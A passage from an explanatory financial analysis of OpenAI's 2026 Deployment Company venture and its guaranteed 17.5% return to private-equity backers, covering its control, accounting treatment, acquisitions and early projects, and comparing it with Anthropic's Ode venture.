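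Whether OpenAI paid too much depends on what the $4 billion would have cost it elsewhere. Suppose it had sold more of its own shares at the $852 billion valuation. The buyers would have earned 17.5% a year if OpenAI was worth about $1.9 trillion after five years, ignoring any shares issued later. OpenAI's managers may well have expected a higher value, in which case the guarantee was the cheaper choice.

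The following months gave them some support. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). On the same rough calculation, $4 billion of shares bought in March would by then have been worth about $5.9 billion. Yet OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so its managers' hopes are not a reliable guide to what investors will pay. If the price of OpenAI's shares falls, their buyers have no claim on the company, whereas DeployCo's investors would still be owed their 17.5%.

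The Financial Times' source defended the deal differently, saying OpenAI was getting "patient capital, locked up for five years". This suits a business with high upfront costs, while a lender would probably want interest during those years. But it is a weak argument for choosing this deal over selling ordinary shares, because ordinary shareholders never have a right to their money back.

A stronger defence is that OpenAI was also paying for access to customers. The Next Web described the investors' portfolio companies as a captive customer base that the firms would provide in return for the guarantee. Brookfield, for example, agreed to invest $500 million across its various funds and companies, and Ranjan said the group had more than 300 operating companies. At the guaranteed minimum of 17.5% a year, $500 million becomes about $1.12 billion after five years, compared with $735 million at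 8%. If OpenAI could have raised the money at 8%, it would be paying an extra $385 million, or roughly $1.3 million for each Brookfield company. OpenAI could earn back the $385 million from a few large contracts.

But "captive" is too strong. When an analyst asked whether the agreement limited Brookfield's ability to invest in deploying other AI models, Ranjan said it did not, and that Brookfield's companies would use whatever tool was best. OpenAI was therefore paying for introductions, with no assurance of sales. A commission on each contract would have cost OpenAI money only when a customer bought something, whereas the guarantee costs it most if customers don't buy.

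The guarantee also gives the investors little reason to send DeployCo customers. Their stake pays the same at any DeployCo valuation below $31.4 billion, so a few more contracts would make no difference to them unless the company was already doing well. Their motive for sending customers must mainly be to improve the companies they own.

Brookfield, at least, seems to have invested mainly for the strategic value. Dehl said in July that this was the bigger reason, and that Brookfield Business Corporation would get that value whether it held $100 million or $150 million. The company had first committed up to $150 million, then kept $100 million and passed the rest to institutional partners, whose demand Dehl described as very strong. Brookfield might have accepted a lower guaranteed return. As far as Dehl's account shows, the institutional partners had no portfolio companies in the arrangement,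 so they probably invested for the 17.5%.

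## The company launched in May 2026

When the Financial Times reported the five-year guarantee in April, the proposed venture was called DeployCo internally and had begun hiring. The newspaper's sources expected the funding to close in early May. On 4 May Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had secured more than $4 billion from 19 investors, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Forms $10 Billion AI Deployment Venture With Private Equity Backing* (2026). Brookfield disclosed its part on 8 May, in the quarterly results of Brookfield Business Corporation (2026), and OpenAI announced the company on 11 May. At that point Brookfield had agreed to invest but had not yet completed the investment. Brookfield Business Corporation told analysts in July that it had done so during the second quarter.

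### How the deal compared with the March proposal

| Term | March proposal | May launch |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money | About $4 billion | More than $4 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | About $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Lead investors | TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield | The same four |
| Other investors | In talks, to take smaller stakes | 15 more, including three consultancies |
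| Board seats | For all four lead investors | Not stated |
| Control | OpenAI expected to own most of the company | OpenAI owns the majority and has control |
| Minimum return | 17.5%, period unclear | 17.5%, reported as yearly, with a cap |
| Early access | To enterprise tools or new models | Not promised by OpenAI, but mentioned by Brookfield |
| Businesses the partners own or back | Potentially hundreds | More than 2,000 |

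OpenAI confirmed the amount raised, the lead investors, the 2,000 businesses and its control of the venture. The valuation and the 17.5% figure come from Axios and other outlets, which cited unnamed sources. The known terms changed little during two months of talks.

Headlines gave DeployCo's valuation as either $10 billion (pre-money) or $14 billion (post-money), but neither figure is good evidence of what it was worth. The guarantee gave the investors less reason to check the business, although The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* took their commitment as a sign that they had checked it and found it sound. If the parties had agreed on a pre-money valuation of $6 billion, the investors' $4 billion would have bought 40% of the company instead of 29%, but their guaranteed minimum would still have been $8.96 billion. The valuation affects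 only what they earn above that minimum, which is also capped, so investors in ordinary shares would have bargained harder over the price.

### The investors

OpenAI gave the number of partners as 19 but named only 15.

| Kind of partner | Names |
|---|---|
| Private equity firms | TPG (lead); Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield (co-leads); Warburg Pincus; WCAS |
| Banks | BBVA, Goldman Sachs |
| Venture and growth investors | B Capital, Emergence Capital, Goanna |
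| Telecommunications company | SoftBank Corp. |
| Consultancies | Bain & Company, Capgemini, McKinsey |

*OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists the technology investor Dragoneer among the backers, so it may be one of the other four. SoftBank Corp. is the Japanese telecommunications business of SoftBank Group, which had invested $30 billion in OpenAI itself in February.

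Brookfield has publicly put its investment at $500 million, about an eighth of the outside money. That buys roughly 3.6% of a company valued at $14 billion. If TPG put in the most, as Reuters' sources expected in March, it committed more than $500 million. The other 17 partners would then have put in at most about $3 billion, an average of less than $180 million each.

BBVA, a Spanish bank, was already a customer. Zhao describes how an OpenAI engineer helped the bank rebuild a tool for analysing credit risk. *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), a notice from the bank's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, confirms the investment.

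### Why consultancies would fund a competitor

The March reports had not mentioned consultancies as investors. Axios offered two explanations for why Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey joined. The generous one was that they would learn more about what OpenAI's technology could do and where it was heading, and could pass this on to clients. The cynical one was that OpenAI had somehow persuaded them "to help fund their own disintermediation", meaning to help pay for a company that would cut them out as middlemen.

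DeployCo's work overlaps with theirs. OpenAI said a typical project would begin with a study of where AI could create the most value, and that DeployCo and the customer's managers would then choose a few processes to rebuild. McKinsey and Bain & Company sell that kind of advice. DeployCo's engineers would then build the systems and connect them to the customer's data and software, which was Capgemini's main task in its February partnership with OpenAI. Capgemini probably has more to lose than McKinsey or Bain, because this kind of technical work is a larger part of its business.

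A share of DeployCo's profits would not make up for lost clients. Suppose a consultancy invests $100 million, which buys about 0.7% of DeployCo, and then loses $100 million a year in fees to it. At a 20% profit margin, the consultancy gives up $20 million a year. If DeployCo earns the same $20 million from that work, the consultancy's share is about $143,000. The guaranteed return would be worth much more, at $17.5 million in the first year. It is unclear whether the consultancies get it, because the Financial Times said it was promised to the private equity backers, while Axios wrote of investors in general.

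The cynical explanation also holds only if DeployCo becomes very large. The Next Web cites analysts' estimates that it will have 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years, and puts the combined staff of Accenture, Deloitte, IBM Consulting and Cognizant in the hundreds of thousands. For some years OpenAI will need other firms to do most of the installation work, and it is paying for their help. Zhao, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report from July, writes that OpenAI was putting $150 million into a separate network of partners that would help sell and install its products. The network included Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Bain & Company, which also owned part of DeployCo.

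The generous explanation therefore seems closer to the truth for the next few years, but it does not explain why the three needed to buy shares. Boston Consulting Group and Accenture kept close ties to OpenAI without being among the named investors. A stake may have brought better information or more joint projects, such as those Bain & Company advertised to its private equity clients. It may also have been a small hedge in case the cynics are right in the long run.

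### How OpenAI keeps control

DeployCo is a limited liability company (LLC) registered in the US state of Delaware, according to the Financial Times. The owners of an LLC can lose what they invest but are not normally responsible for its debts. They can also largely decide in a private contract who votes, who shares in the profits and who gets paid first. That flexibility suits a deal with a guaranteed minimum, a cap and unequal votes. Delaware does not require the owners to file the contract publicly, which helps explain why so many of the terms remain unknown.

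OpenAI holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary ones, according to a person who described the structure to the Financial Times. If OpenAI owns about 71% of DeployCo, it doesn't yet need the extra votes for a majority, but it would if DeployCo issued enough new shares to reduce that stake below half. The number of votes per share has not been reported. If each of OpenAI's shares carried ten votes and all others carried one, OpenAI would keep its majority until its stake fell to about 9%.

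The outside investors have much less formal power. Ranjan told analysts in May that Brookfield had "standard minority governance". Such rights usually let investors see the accounts and block changes to the terms of their own shares, but not run the company.

Some investors also have separate contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray represented Advent, Bain and Brookfield as a group in negotiating "commercial agreements", and its team included specialists in intellectual property and employment. The terms are not public, but they may cover the firms' access to DeployCo's engineers and technology, which would matter more to the firms' portfolio companies than a vote on DeployCo's board.

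### What OpenAI put in

According to the Financial Times' original account, OpenAI would contribute $500 million "of its equity" and could add $1 billion later, for a total of at most $1.5 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* says that OpenAI would start with $500 million and could later add as much as $1.5 billion, which could be misread as a cash contribution of up to $2 billion.

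"Its equity" means shares in OpenAI. The Financial Times also says DeployCo could use "the OpenAI equity held by the joint venture" to buy technology and intellectual property, which would make no sense if the $500 million were cash. The form of the optional $1 billion is less clear. All of this comes from people who spoke before the deal closed, and OpenAI did not mention its own contribution at the launch.

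Paying in OpenAI shares lets DeployCo keep its cash for salaries and offer the owners of a small engineering firm a stake they may prefer to shares in a new services company. OpenAI spends no cash, but its existing shareholders own slightly less of the company. At OpenAI's spring valuation of $852 billion, $500 million in shares was about 0.06% of the company. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, those shares would be worth roughly $730 million to DeployCo if it still held them all and OpenAI had issued no more since.

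If OpenAI's shares were part of DeployCo's $10 billion pre-money valuation, as Axios' total of $14 billion suggests, then all but $500 million of that valuation was for OpenAI's technology, name, staff and expected customers, which are hard to price. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI would lend employees to DeployCo, and that Brad Lightcap, who was managing the venture, had overseen the hiring of dozens of forward-deployed engineers.

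### Whether DeployCo takes costs off OpenAI's accounts

In March, two of Reuters' sources expected a separate venture to ease the cost pressure on OpenAI before it listed its shares. US accounting rules make it very unlikely that DeployCo could build a large organisation without the cost appearing on OpenAI's income statement, although The Next Web wrote in May that it could.

The term "joint venture" is part of the confusion. Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, a notice from OpenAI's law firm, uses it for DeployCo. OpenAI says that it controls DeployCo, and a parent must normally consolidate a company it controls, which means adding all of the company's revenue, costs and debts to its own, even if it owns only 71%. In accounting, the partners in a joint venture share control, and each normally reports its part of the profit or loss on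 a single line. If DeployCo were accounted for that way, OpenAI would keep DeployCo's salaries out of its own costs, although its share of any loss would still reduce its profit.

The guarantee strengthens the case for consolidation. Topic 810, the US accounting standard on consolidation, has a special test for companies whose shareholders do not carry the normal risks of ownership, as when someone has guaranteed them a return. Whoever directs such a company's main activities and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains must consolidate it, however the shares are split. OpenAI appears to meet both conditions. It could probably avoid consolidation only by giving up real control, for example by letting the investors veto DeployCo's ordinary budgets.

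Consolidated accounts show how much of a subsidiary's loss belongs to outside owners, which could have reduced the loss attributed to OpenAI's shareholders. If DeployCo had revenue of $300 million and costs of $1.3 billion in its first full year, OpenAI would report all of the revenue and costs, and therefore the full $1 billion loss. If the investors held ordinary shares, about $286 million of that loss would be attributed to them and $714 million to OpenAI's shareholders.

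Because their return is guaranteed, the investors do not share the loss. OpenAI's shareholders would probably bear the full $1 billion, plus the $700 million that the investors earn in the first year, for a total of $1.7 billion. If OpenAI had sold its own shares to build the same business inside the company, the loss would have been $1 billion. On this measure, the venture makes OpenAI's results look worse.

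The investors' $4 billion can pay DeployCo's engineers for years, so OpenAI does not have to find that cash while it is also paying for computing. OpenAI may also be able to report DeployCo separately, which would let prospective shareholders see how the rest of the business was doing. That is closer to the other benefit Reuters' sources mentioned, clearer figures, than to making costs disappear.

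The amounts are manageable for OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI ended the third quarter with annualised revenue of $50 billion. The $1.7 billion in the example is 3.4% of that.

### Debt, equity or something between

OpenAI must also decide how to classify the investors' $4 billion on its balance sheet. Brookfield Business Corporation calls its part "preferred equity" with a "contracted return", but the classification depends mainly on who can force a payment, and when.

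If the contract requires OpenAI or DeployCo to buy the investors out on a fixed date, the stake counts as debt under Topic 480, the US accounting standard for distinguishing liabilities from equity. OpenAI would then report interest expense equal to the growth in what it owes. At 17.5% compounded annually, that expense would rise from $700 million in the first year to about $1.33 billion in the fifth. Paying in OpenAI shares might not change this, because a promise to deliver shares worth a fixed sum can also count as a liability under the standard.

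If the investors can choose whether to be bought out, their stake would probably count as temporary equity, a category that US regulators require for listed companies. It appears between debt and shareholders' equity and covers shares that a company may have to buy back for reasons outside its control. Growth in the investors' claim would not count as interest, but it would generally reduce the profit left for OpenAI's ordinary shareholders.

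The stake could count as permanent equity only if nobody outside OpenAI could force OpenAI or DeployCo to buy the shares back. In that case, OpenAI might have to account for its guarantee separately.

Axios reported in May that investors could leave after five years. If that means they can demand their money, temporary equity looks the most likely of the three accounting treatments. It would keep the $4 billion out of OpenAI's reported debt, which may be useful because the company needs to borrow. The cost to OpenAI's shareholders would be much the same under all three, since the investors' claim grows by 17.5% a year in each case.

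### What OpenAI's stock-market filing would reveal

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially to list its shares, saying it expected the news to leak (Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). It had not decided when to list and said it might "be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In early November, Deutscher reported that OpenAI planned to go public in 2027.

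US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins formally presenting the shares to investors. The filing must contain audited accounts, a description of the main risks, and any contracts important enough to affect the value of the shares. The accounts would show whether OpenAI consolidates DeployCo and how it classifies the outside stake. If it classifies the stake as temporary equity, the notes should show when the investors can ask for their money and how much they would receive. The filing might also show what the cap is, who pays first under the guarantee, and whether OpenAI can pay in shares.

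OpenAI may not have to say much about DeployCo's performance. It would have to publish DeployCo's revenue and profit separately only if DeployCo were large enough and managed as a distinct part of OpenAI's business. The guarantee is also small beside OpenAI's other obligations. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, and the most it could owe DeployCo's investors is about 1.3% of that. OpenAI could therefore reasonably describe the whole arrangement in a few paragraphs.

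The guarantee runs for five years, until about the middle of 2031, so its final cost would still be unknown if OpenAI listed its shares in 2027. Investors who bought those shares would bear part of the cost if DeployCo fell short.

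## Anthropic's competing venture

Anthropic persuaded private equity firms to fund a similar company without promising them a return. It raised less money than OpenAI and gave up control, but took on far less risk.

### From the March talks to Ode

Press reports in March 2026 put Anthropic's proposed venture at about $1 billion and named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira as the private equity firms in the talks. Reuters' sources said Anthropic was offering common equity with no guaranteed minimum return. On 4 May, Anthropic (2026) announced the company jointly with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, the Singaporean state investor GIC and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital also invested, but Permira was not listed as an investor.

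The announcement gave no sums. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) put the total commitment at $1.5 billion. Reports differ slightly on who pledged what. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Anthropic had each pledged about $300 million, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). In May, Chowdhry cited a Financial Times report that gave the same figure for Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Both could be right if all four pledged $300 million, which would leave $300 million for the other five investors. Axios's sources described Anthropic as a minority shareholder on a par with the lead investors, which supports the Journal's account of Anthropic's pledge. A $300 million pledge would buy 20% of the company.

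Anthropic already had a team that helped customers use Claude, but Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, told Axios that there were limits to how far that team could grow. The new company would serve mid-sized businesses. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) mentions community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems that cannot build AI systems themselves. It describes how engineers might meet the doctors and IT staff of a group of medical practices, find out what takes up their time, and build tools for paperwork and medical coding.

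Anthropic left the largest companies to consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) nevertheless presents the venture as a challenge to them. OpenAI dealt with the same conflict by making three consultancies shareholders in DeployCo.

On 21 May the still unnamed venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that built AI systems for businesses, for an undisclosed price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported that Fractional had been working with OpenAI for 11 months and would end that partnership. Its co-founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, became the venture's chief executive and chief technology officer. On 15 July Hellman & Friedman (2026) and its partners introduced the venture as "Ode with Anthropic", or Ode.

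### How the two structures differ

| Term | Ode | DeployCo |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1.5 billion, including about $300 million from Anthropic | More than $4 billion from outside investors |
| Valuation | About $1.5 billion, including the new money | $10 billion before the new money, about $14 billion after |
| AI company's stake | About 20% (calculated) | About 71% (calculated) |
| Control | Anthropic is a minority holder, on a par with the lead investors | OpenAI has control |
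| Outside investors' shares | Common equity, as offered in March | Preferred equity |
| Floor | None in the March offer | 17.5%, reported as yearly over five years |
| Cap | None reported | Yes, at an unknown level |
| Named backers | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs, Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, GIC, Sequoia Capital | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and ten others |

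According to Axios, Ode was valued at the $1.5 billion it raised, so its investors in effect paid nothing extra for Anthropic's name and technology. OpenAI's partners accepted a value of $10 billion for what OpenAI brought to DeployCo, although OpenAI was reportedly investing only about $500 million. However, their guaranteed return gave them little reason to negotiate a lower value.

### Who gains and who loses

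The table below shows what an outside investor would have after five years for every $100 put into each venture. It assumes that Ode's investors hold common equity, that neither venture issues new shares or pays anything out early, and that OpenAI can honour its guarantee.

| Venture's value compared with its opening value | Ode investor | DeployCo investor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | $0 | $224 |
| Unchanged | $100 | $224 |
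| Double | $200 | $224 |
| Five times | $500 | $500, or less if the cap applies |

Ode would have to be worth about $3.4 billion after five years for its investors to match DeployCo's guaranteed minimum return. Ode's investors would do much worse than DeployCo's if their venture performed badly, but in exchange they get a full share of any large success.

The AI companies are in the reverse position. Anthropic would lose about $300 million if Ode became worthless, while OpenAI could owe DeployCo's investors $8.96 billion if DeployCo did. That is about 30 times as much, although DeployCo raised only a little over three times as much outside money as Ode. If both ventures grew to ten times their opening value, Anthropic's stake would be worth $3 billion and OpenAI's $100 billion, plus any gains that the cap kept from DeployCo's investors.

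Anthropic can accept a small stake because it also earns money when Ode's customers use Claude. Suppose those customers pay Ode $500 million a year and Ode keeps 20% of that as profit. Anthropic's share would be $20 million. If the finished systems use $200 million worth of Claude a year, Anthropic would earn more from that usage than from its stake as long as its profit margin on the usage is above 10%. OpenAI also earns money from usage, but has promised far more to get it.

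Anthropic's accounts should also look better, because it does not control Ode and so probably does not have to consolidate it. If Ode lost $200 million in a year, Anthropic would probably report about $40 million of the loss and none of Ode's salaries. OpenAI is unlikely to get the same benefit while it controls DeployCo.

Ode's investors also have a stronger reason to find customers for it. Blackstone's stake gains about 20 cents for every dollar Ode gains in value, whereas DeployCo's investors get the same guaranteed minimum unless DeployCo more than doubles in value.

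Anthropic gave up the power to decide how Ode works, including which models it installs. Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", which *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) defines as using Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' models otherwise. This suits the other shareholders, who together own about 80% of Ode and make money from satisfied customers whichever models those customers use. Anthropic still has some influence because its engineers work inside Ode's team.

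It is unclear whether DeployCo's engineers may install a rival's model when it would serve the customer better. The Next Web described their job as deploying OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has enough control to limit them to those. The portfolio companies of at least TPG and Brookfield can still use other AI providers.

### The exclusivity rule and Goldman Sachs

Axios reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that shareholders in either venture "are said to be precluded from investing in the other". The public lists of backers fit this account except for Goldman Sachs, which is on both. OpenAI has not named four of DeployCo's 19 partners.

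Such a rule would stop an investor from learning one AI company's plans while helping to finance its competitor. It also divides much of the buyout industry between the two ventures, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Apollo backing Anthropic's and TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield backing OpenAI's. But the reported rule covers only the ventures. TPG's funds, for example, own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

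Axios suggested that Goldman Sachs got its exception because both AI companies wanted the bank to help manage their stock-market listings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed later, in October, is consistent with this because it lists Goldman Sachs first among the underwriters, the banks that sell the new shares to investors. That position usually goes to the bank leading the sale. Goldman would have been an obvious candidate anyway, so the filing does not prove that the investment and the listing were connected.

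Goldman also differs from the other lead backers in whose money and companies it brings to the venture. Marc Nachmann, who runs its asset and wealth management business, called Ode an "investment opportunity for our clients" in the May announcement and said it could help the many companies in the bank's investment portfolio. A bank with clients on both sides has less reason to commit to only one AI company.

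### Ode's engineers and customers

Ode had about 160 people by August, according to the Journal's report. Rodney Zemmel, who runs Blackstone's operating team, said Blackstone liked their seniority: "It's not like a bunch of kids who just learned AI." Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic* lists Zemmel as a member of Ode's board. On 20 August Ode bought Casper Studios, which helps companies connect Claude to the systems they already use (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*). Casper was the second consultancy Ode had bought, and neither price was disclosed.

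Money does not limit Ode's growth. At the median advertised salary for forward-deployed engineers, about $188,000, a staff of 160 would cost $30 million a year, or 2% of the $1.5 billion. Senior engineers cost more, and Ode has acquisitions to pay for, but it could still afford to be many times larger.

Ode's main obstacle is a shortage of engineers, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a November article in The Information. In October Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 a person, which could pay for a course but not for years of experience, so the programme may do little to increase the supply of the senior people Ode wants.

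Ode was working with several dozen companies by November. Its investors owned about half of them, and Blackstone alone owned at least six. The rest are fairly good evidence that Ode, at only six months old, can sell beyond its owners' portfolios.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays the Journal's account of some of the work. At Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, Ode's engineers work in teams of three on a "digital doorman", a camera service that recognises familiar faces and reports deliveries. Chamberlain expects the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, up from a forecast of at most $160 million before the work with Ode. This is a company's forecast for a product still in development, and Blackstone has reason to be optimistic about it because it owns Chamberlain and a fifth of Ode. At the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, engineers are mapping how auditors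 work so that AI agents can take over some of the steps.

LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, paid Ode a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers. Le Fil IA reports that setup now takes 90 days or less, down from 120. LogicGate owns the agent outright and has begun selling it to other companies.

Most of Ode's customers keep their software on similar terms and can use or resell it without paying royalties. Anthropic's own engineering team tries to keep what it builds and license it to the customer, a condition some companies have refused. Ode can therefore offer customers better terms than Anthropic, one of its largest shareholders. As of March, OpenAI planned for its venture to take a share of revenue from some products and co-own others, an approach closer to that of Anthropic's in-house team.

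Letting customers own the code Ode writes for them makes Ode easier to hire but may slow its growth. Lin had said the venture would develop "templates" for use at one company after another. Ode can still reuse methods and experience, but if each customer owns the code, Ode may have to write more of the next system from scratch.

### Charging for results

The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* describes Ode's attempt to change how it charges. Most of Ode's customers pay a fixed fee for building and launching a system. Unlike hourly billing, this rewards Ode for working quickly, but the customer pays the same even if the system turns out to be of little use. A performance bonus would shift some of that risk to Ode and let it earn more from its best work.

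Fewer than 10% of customers pay such bonuses, according to Le Fil IA. The two sides must first agree on what to measure, what the starting level is and what counts as success. Ode therefore negotiates the bonus after the customer has signed, once an exploratory phase has produced some data.

Even with good data, Ode and a customer may disagree about how much of an increase in earnings came from AI. Suppose a division earns $20 million a year and Ode is due 10% of any increase. Earnings rise to $25 million, but $3 million of the increase comes from a price rise unrelated to AI. Ode could claim $500,000, while the customer could argue that it owes only $200,000.

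Some of Ode's executives had proposed that it share in the gains another way, by investing in its customers. Blackstone's teams rejected this and preferred bonuses, usually tied to earnings targets in a particular division. This was probably because, when a Blackstone fund owns the customer, any shares Ode held would take part of the rise in that company's value away from the fund, and Blackstone owns only about a fifth of Ode. However, all of the Blackstone companies that use Ode still pay fixed fees rather than bonuses.

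Hyde, a smaller competitor, has gone further by tying nearly half of its contract revenue to results. It sends two engineers to a customer for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Its targets include the number of cars a customer sells, which is harder to dispute than a division's profit, although a dealer can sell more cars for reasons unrelated to AI. Hyde's backers include Bain Capital Ventures, whose parent is a lead investor in DeployCo, so the reported exclusivity rule evidently does not cover every rival.

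## What the Deployment Company has done since its launch

Far less is public about DeployCo's work than about Ode's. Zhao, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that DeployCo was still choosing its first customers in late July, more than two months after its launch. By early August it had begun work at a company owned by TPG. Until then, its most visible activity was buying engineering firms. A team inside OpenAI, not DeployCo, produced the most detailed result of OpenAI's approach, at the Spanish bank BBVA.

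### How a project works

A DeployCo project starts with a study of the customer's business, which OpenAI calls a "focused diagnostic". The customer's managers then help choose a few workflows. DeployCo's engineers design a new version of each, build and test it inside the customer's organisation, and put it into daily use.

One early customer is Conservice, a utility management company that TPG owns. TPG told analysts in August that the project focused on automating how Conservice takes in bills and resolves exceptions, which are bills that the normal process cannot handle. The project also uses machine learning to improve quality control.

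OpenAI says the engineers connect its models to the customer's data, tools, controls and business processes. For a utility bill, the data might be account records and earlier bills, and the tools would include the program staff use to enter charges. One control might require a person to approve any charge above $10,000. The business process would determine who gets the bill when an agent cannot read it. Much of this differs between companies, which is a good reason to send engineers instead of selling a finished product.

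Testing is important because even a low error rate can produce many errors. An agent that handles 98% of bills correctly would do well in a demonstration, but a company that used it to process a million bills a year would have 20,000 mistakes to find.

DeployCo has a conflict of interest when it advises customers on where AI would help, because it then gets paid to install the AI. OpenAI's description of the work mentions only OpenAI's models. Consultancies that both recommend and build systems have a similar conflict, and customers have some protection because they help choose the workflows.

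OpenAI also promised systems that would improve as new models came out. If the connections to a customer's data and software already work, switching to a better model could be fairly cheap. But a new model may handle some cases differently, so someone has to repeat the tests. At the launch, OpenAI did not say who would do this or who would maintain the systems after the engineers left.

Colin Jarvis runs OpenAI's in-house programme of forward-deployed engineers. According to Zhao, he said that a team usually has one to five of these engineers and works with a customer for months to years, depending on whether the project ends with a trial or continues to a full installation. This is the best available guide to the size of DeployCo's projects, but its teams may differ, although some of their members come from Jarvis's programme.

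At that size, DeployCo can serve only a small part of its potential market. If it had 400 engineers in teams of three, it could work with about 133 customers at once. If each customer took a year, it would need 15 years to reach the 2,000 businesses that its partners own or back. With 4,000 engineers, the most that analysts expected within three years, it would need a year and a half.

DeployCo could go faster by reusing what it builds. OpenAI said it wanted to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations. If reusing the Conservice system halved the work at the next company with a similar problem, the same engineers could serve twice as many such companies. Reuse would be easier if DeployCo kept some rights to its software, as OpenAI planned in March, than if customers owned all of it, as most of Ode's customers do.

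OpenAI has not published DeployCo's prices, and it is unclear whether any customer has agreed to share revenue or co-own a product. Salaries give a rough idea of the minimum cost to a customer. Three engineers at the median advertised salary cost $564,000 a year, before benefits, travel or any profit for DeployCo. That is more than 5% of earnings for a company that earns $10 million a year, and the company would presumably also pay to use the models.

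### Engineers bought and borrowed

On the day it launched DeployCo, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the game developer Supercell. OpenAI wrote that Tomoro's people would join DeployCo "from day one", but the purchase needed regulatory approval and OpenAI expected it to take some months, so DeployCo must have depended on people from OpenAI at first.

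In July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope. Its founders came from Palantir, where the job of forward-deployed engineer began. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that the deal would give DeployCo "hundreds" of these engineers in total. The price was not public, and OpenAI had not disclosed one for Tomoro either.

It is unclear whether either purchase has closed. Zhao writes as if DeployCo already owned both firms in late July, but Axios reported that the Northslope deal was still subject to regulatory approval, so the "hundreds" may have included people who did not yet work for DeployCo. It is also unclear whether DeployCo has bought any other firms since.

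Buying whole firms gives DeployCo teams that have already worked together, and it may also bring in some of their customers. These purchases do little to end the general shortage of engineers who can install AI, because Tomoro's and Northslope's staff were already doing this work. Some of the staff could also leave after the sale. The Financial Times reported that DeployCo could pay the owners in OpenAI shares, which might persuade them to stay.

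DeployCo's $4 billion could pay thousands of engineers for years, so its growth probably depends more on finding suitable people and firms than on raising money.

OpenAI has also lent DeployCo some of its forward-deployed engineers, according to Zhao. The loans give DeployCo people who know OpenAI's models well, but leave OpenAI with fewer engineers for its own customers. They will also make DeployCo's results harder to judge. If OpenAI pays the engineers and DeployCo collects the fees, for example, DeployCo will look more profitable than it is. The terms of the loans are not public.

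DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, previously led more than 100 forward-deployed engineers at OpenAI. He told the Journal that the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been so large. Brad Lightcap managed the venture while OpenAI was setting it up, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has since become its chief executive.

### Which customers come first

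Zhao reports that DeployCo planned to give priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI. This is surprising, because the private equity firms that funded the venture wanted engineers for their own companies. But a long-standing customer has probably already approved OpenAI's security arrangements and has staff who know its products, so a new team of engineers has a better chance of early success.

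The choice could still disappoint some investors. Many of the companies that most need outside engineers are midsized businesses that have done little with AI, and few of those are likely to have a long history with OpenAI. In August, TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, described DeployCo as a way to remove the obstacles to AI adoption "among large enterprises".

At least one investor's company, TPG's Conservice, became an early DeployCo customer. TPG is DeployCo's largest investor, so this fits the sceptics' prediction in March that the lead partners would benefit most. But one customer is not enough to confirm the prediction, and TPG may just have had a suitable company ready.

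### What the BBVA result means

BBVA's staff had spent months on an AI application for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer helped them rebuild it. According to Zhao, the application's accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%. Fran Martínez López, who is in charge of transforming the bank's risk work, told the Journal that OpenAI had shown the team how to build this kind of tool.

The new design includes agents that review what other agents produce. BBVA's exact arrangement is not public, but in a typical design one agent might write an assessment of a borrower's debts. Another would check each figure against the borrower's accounts and send the assessment back if something did not match.

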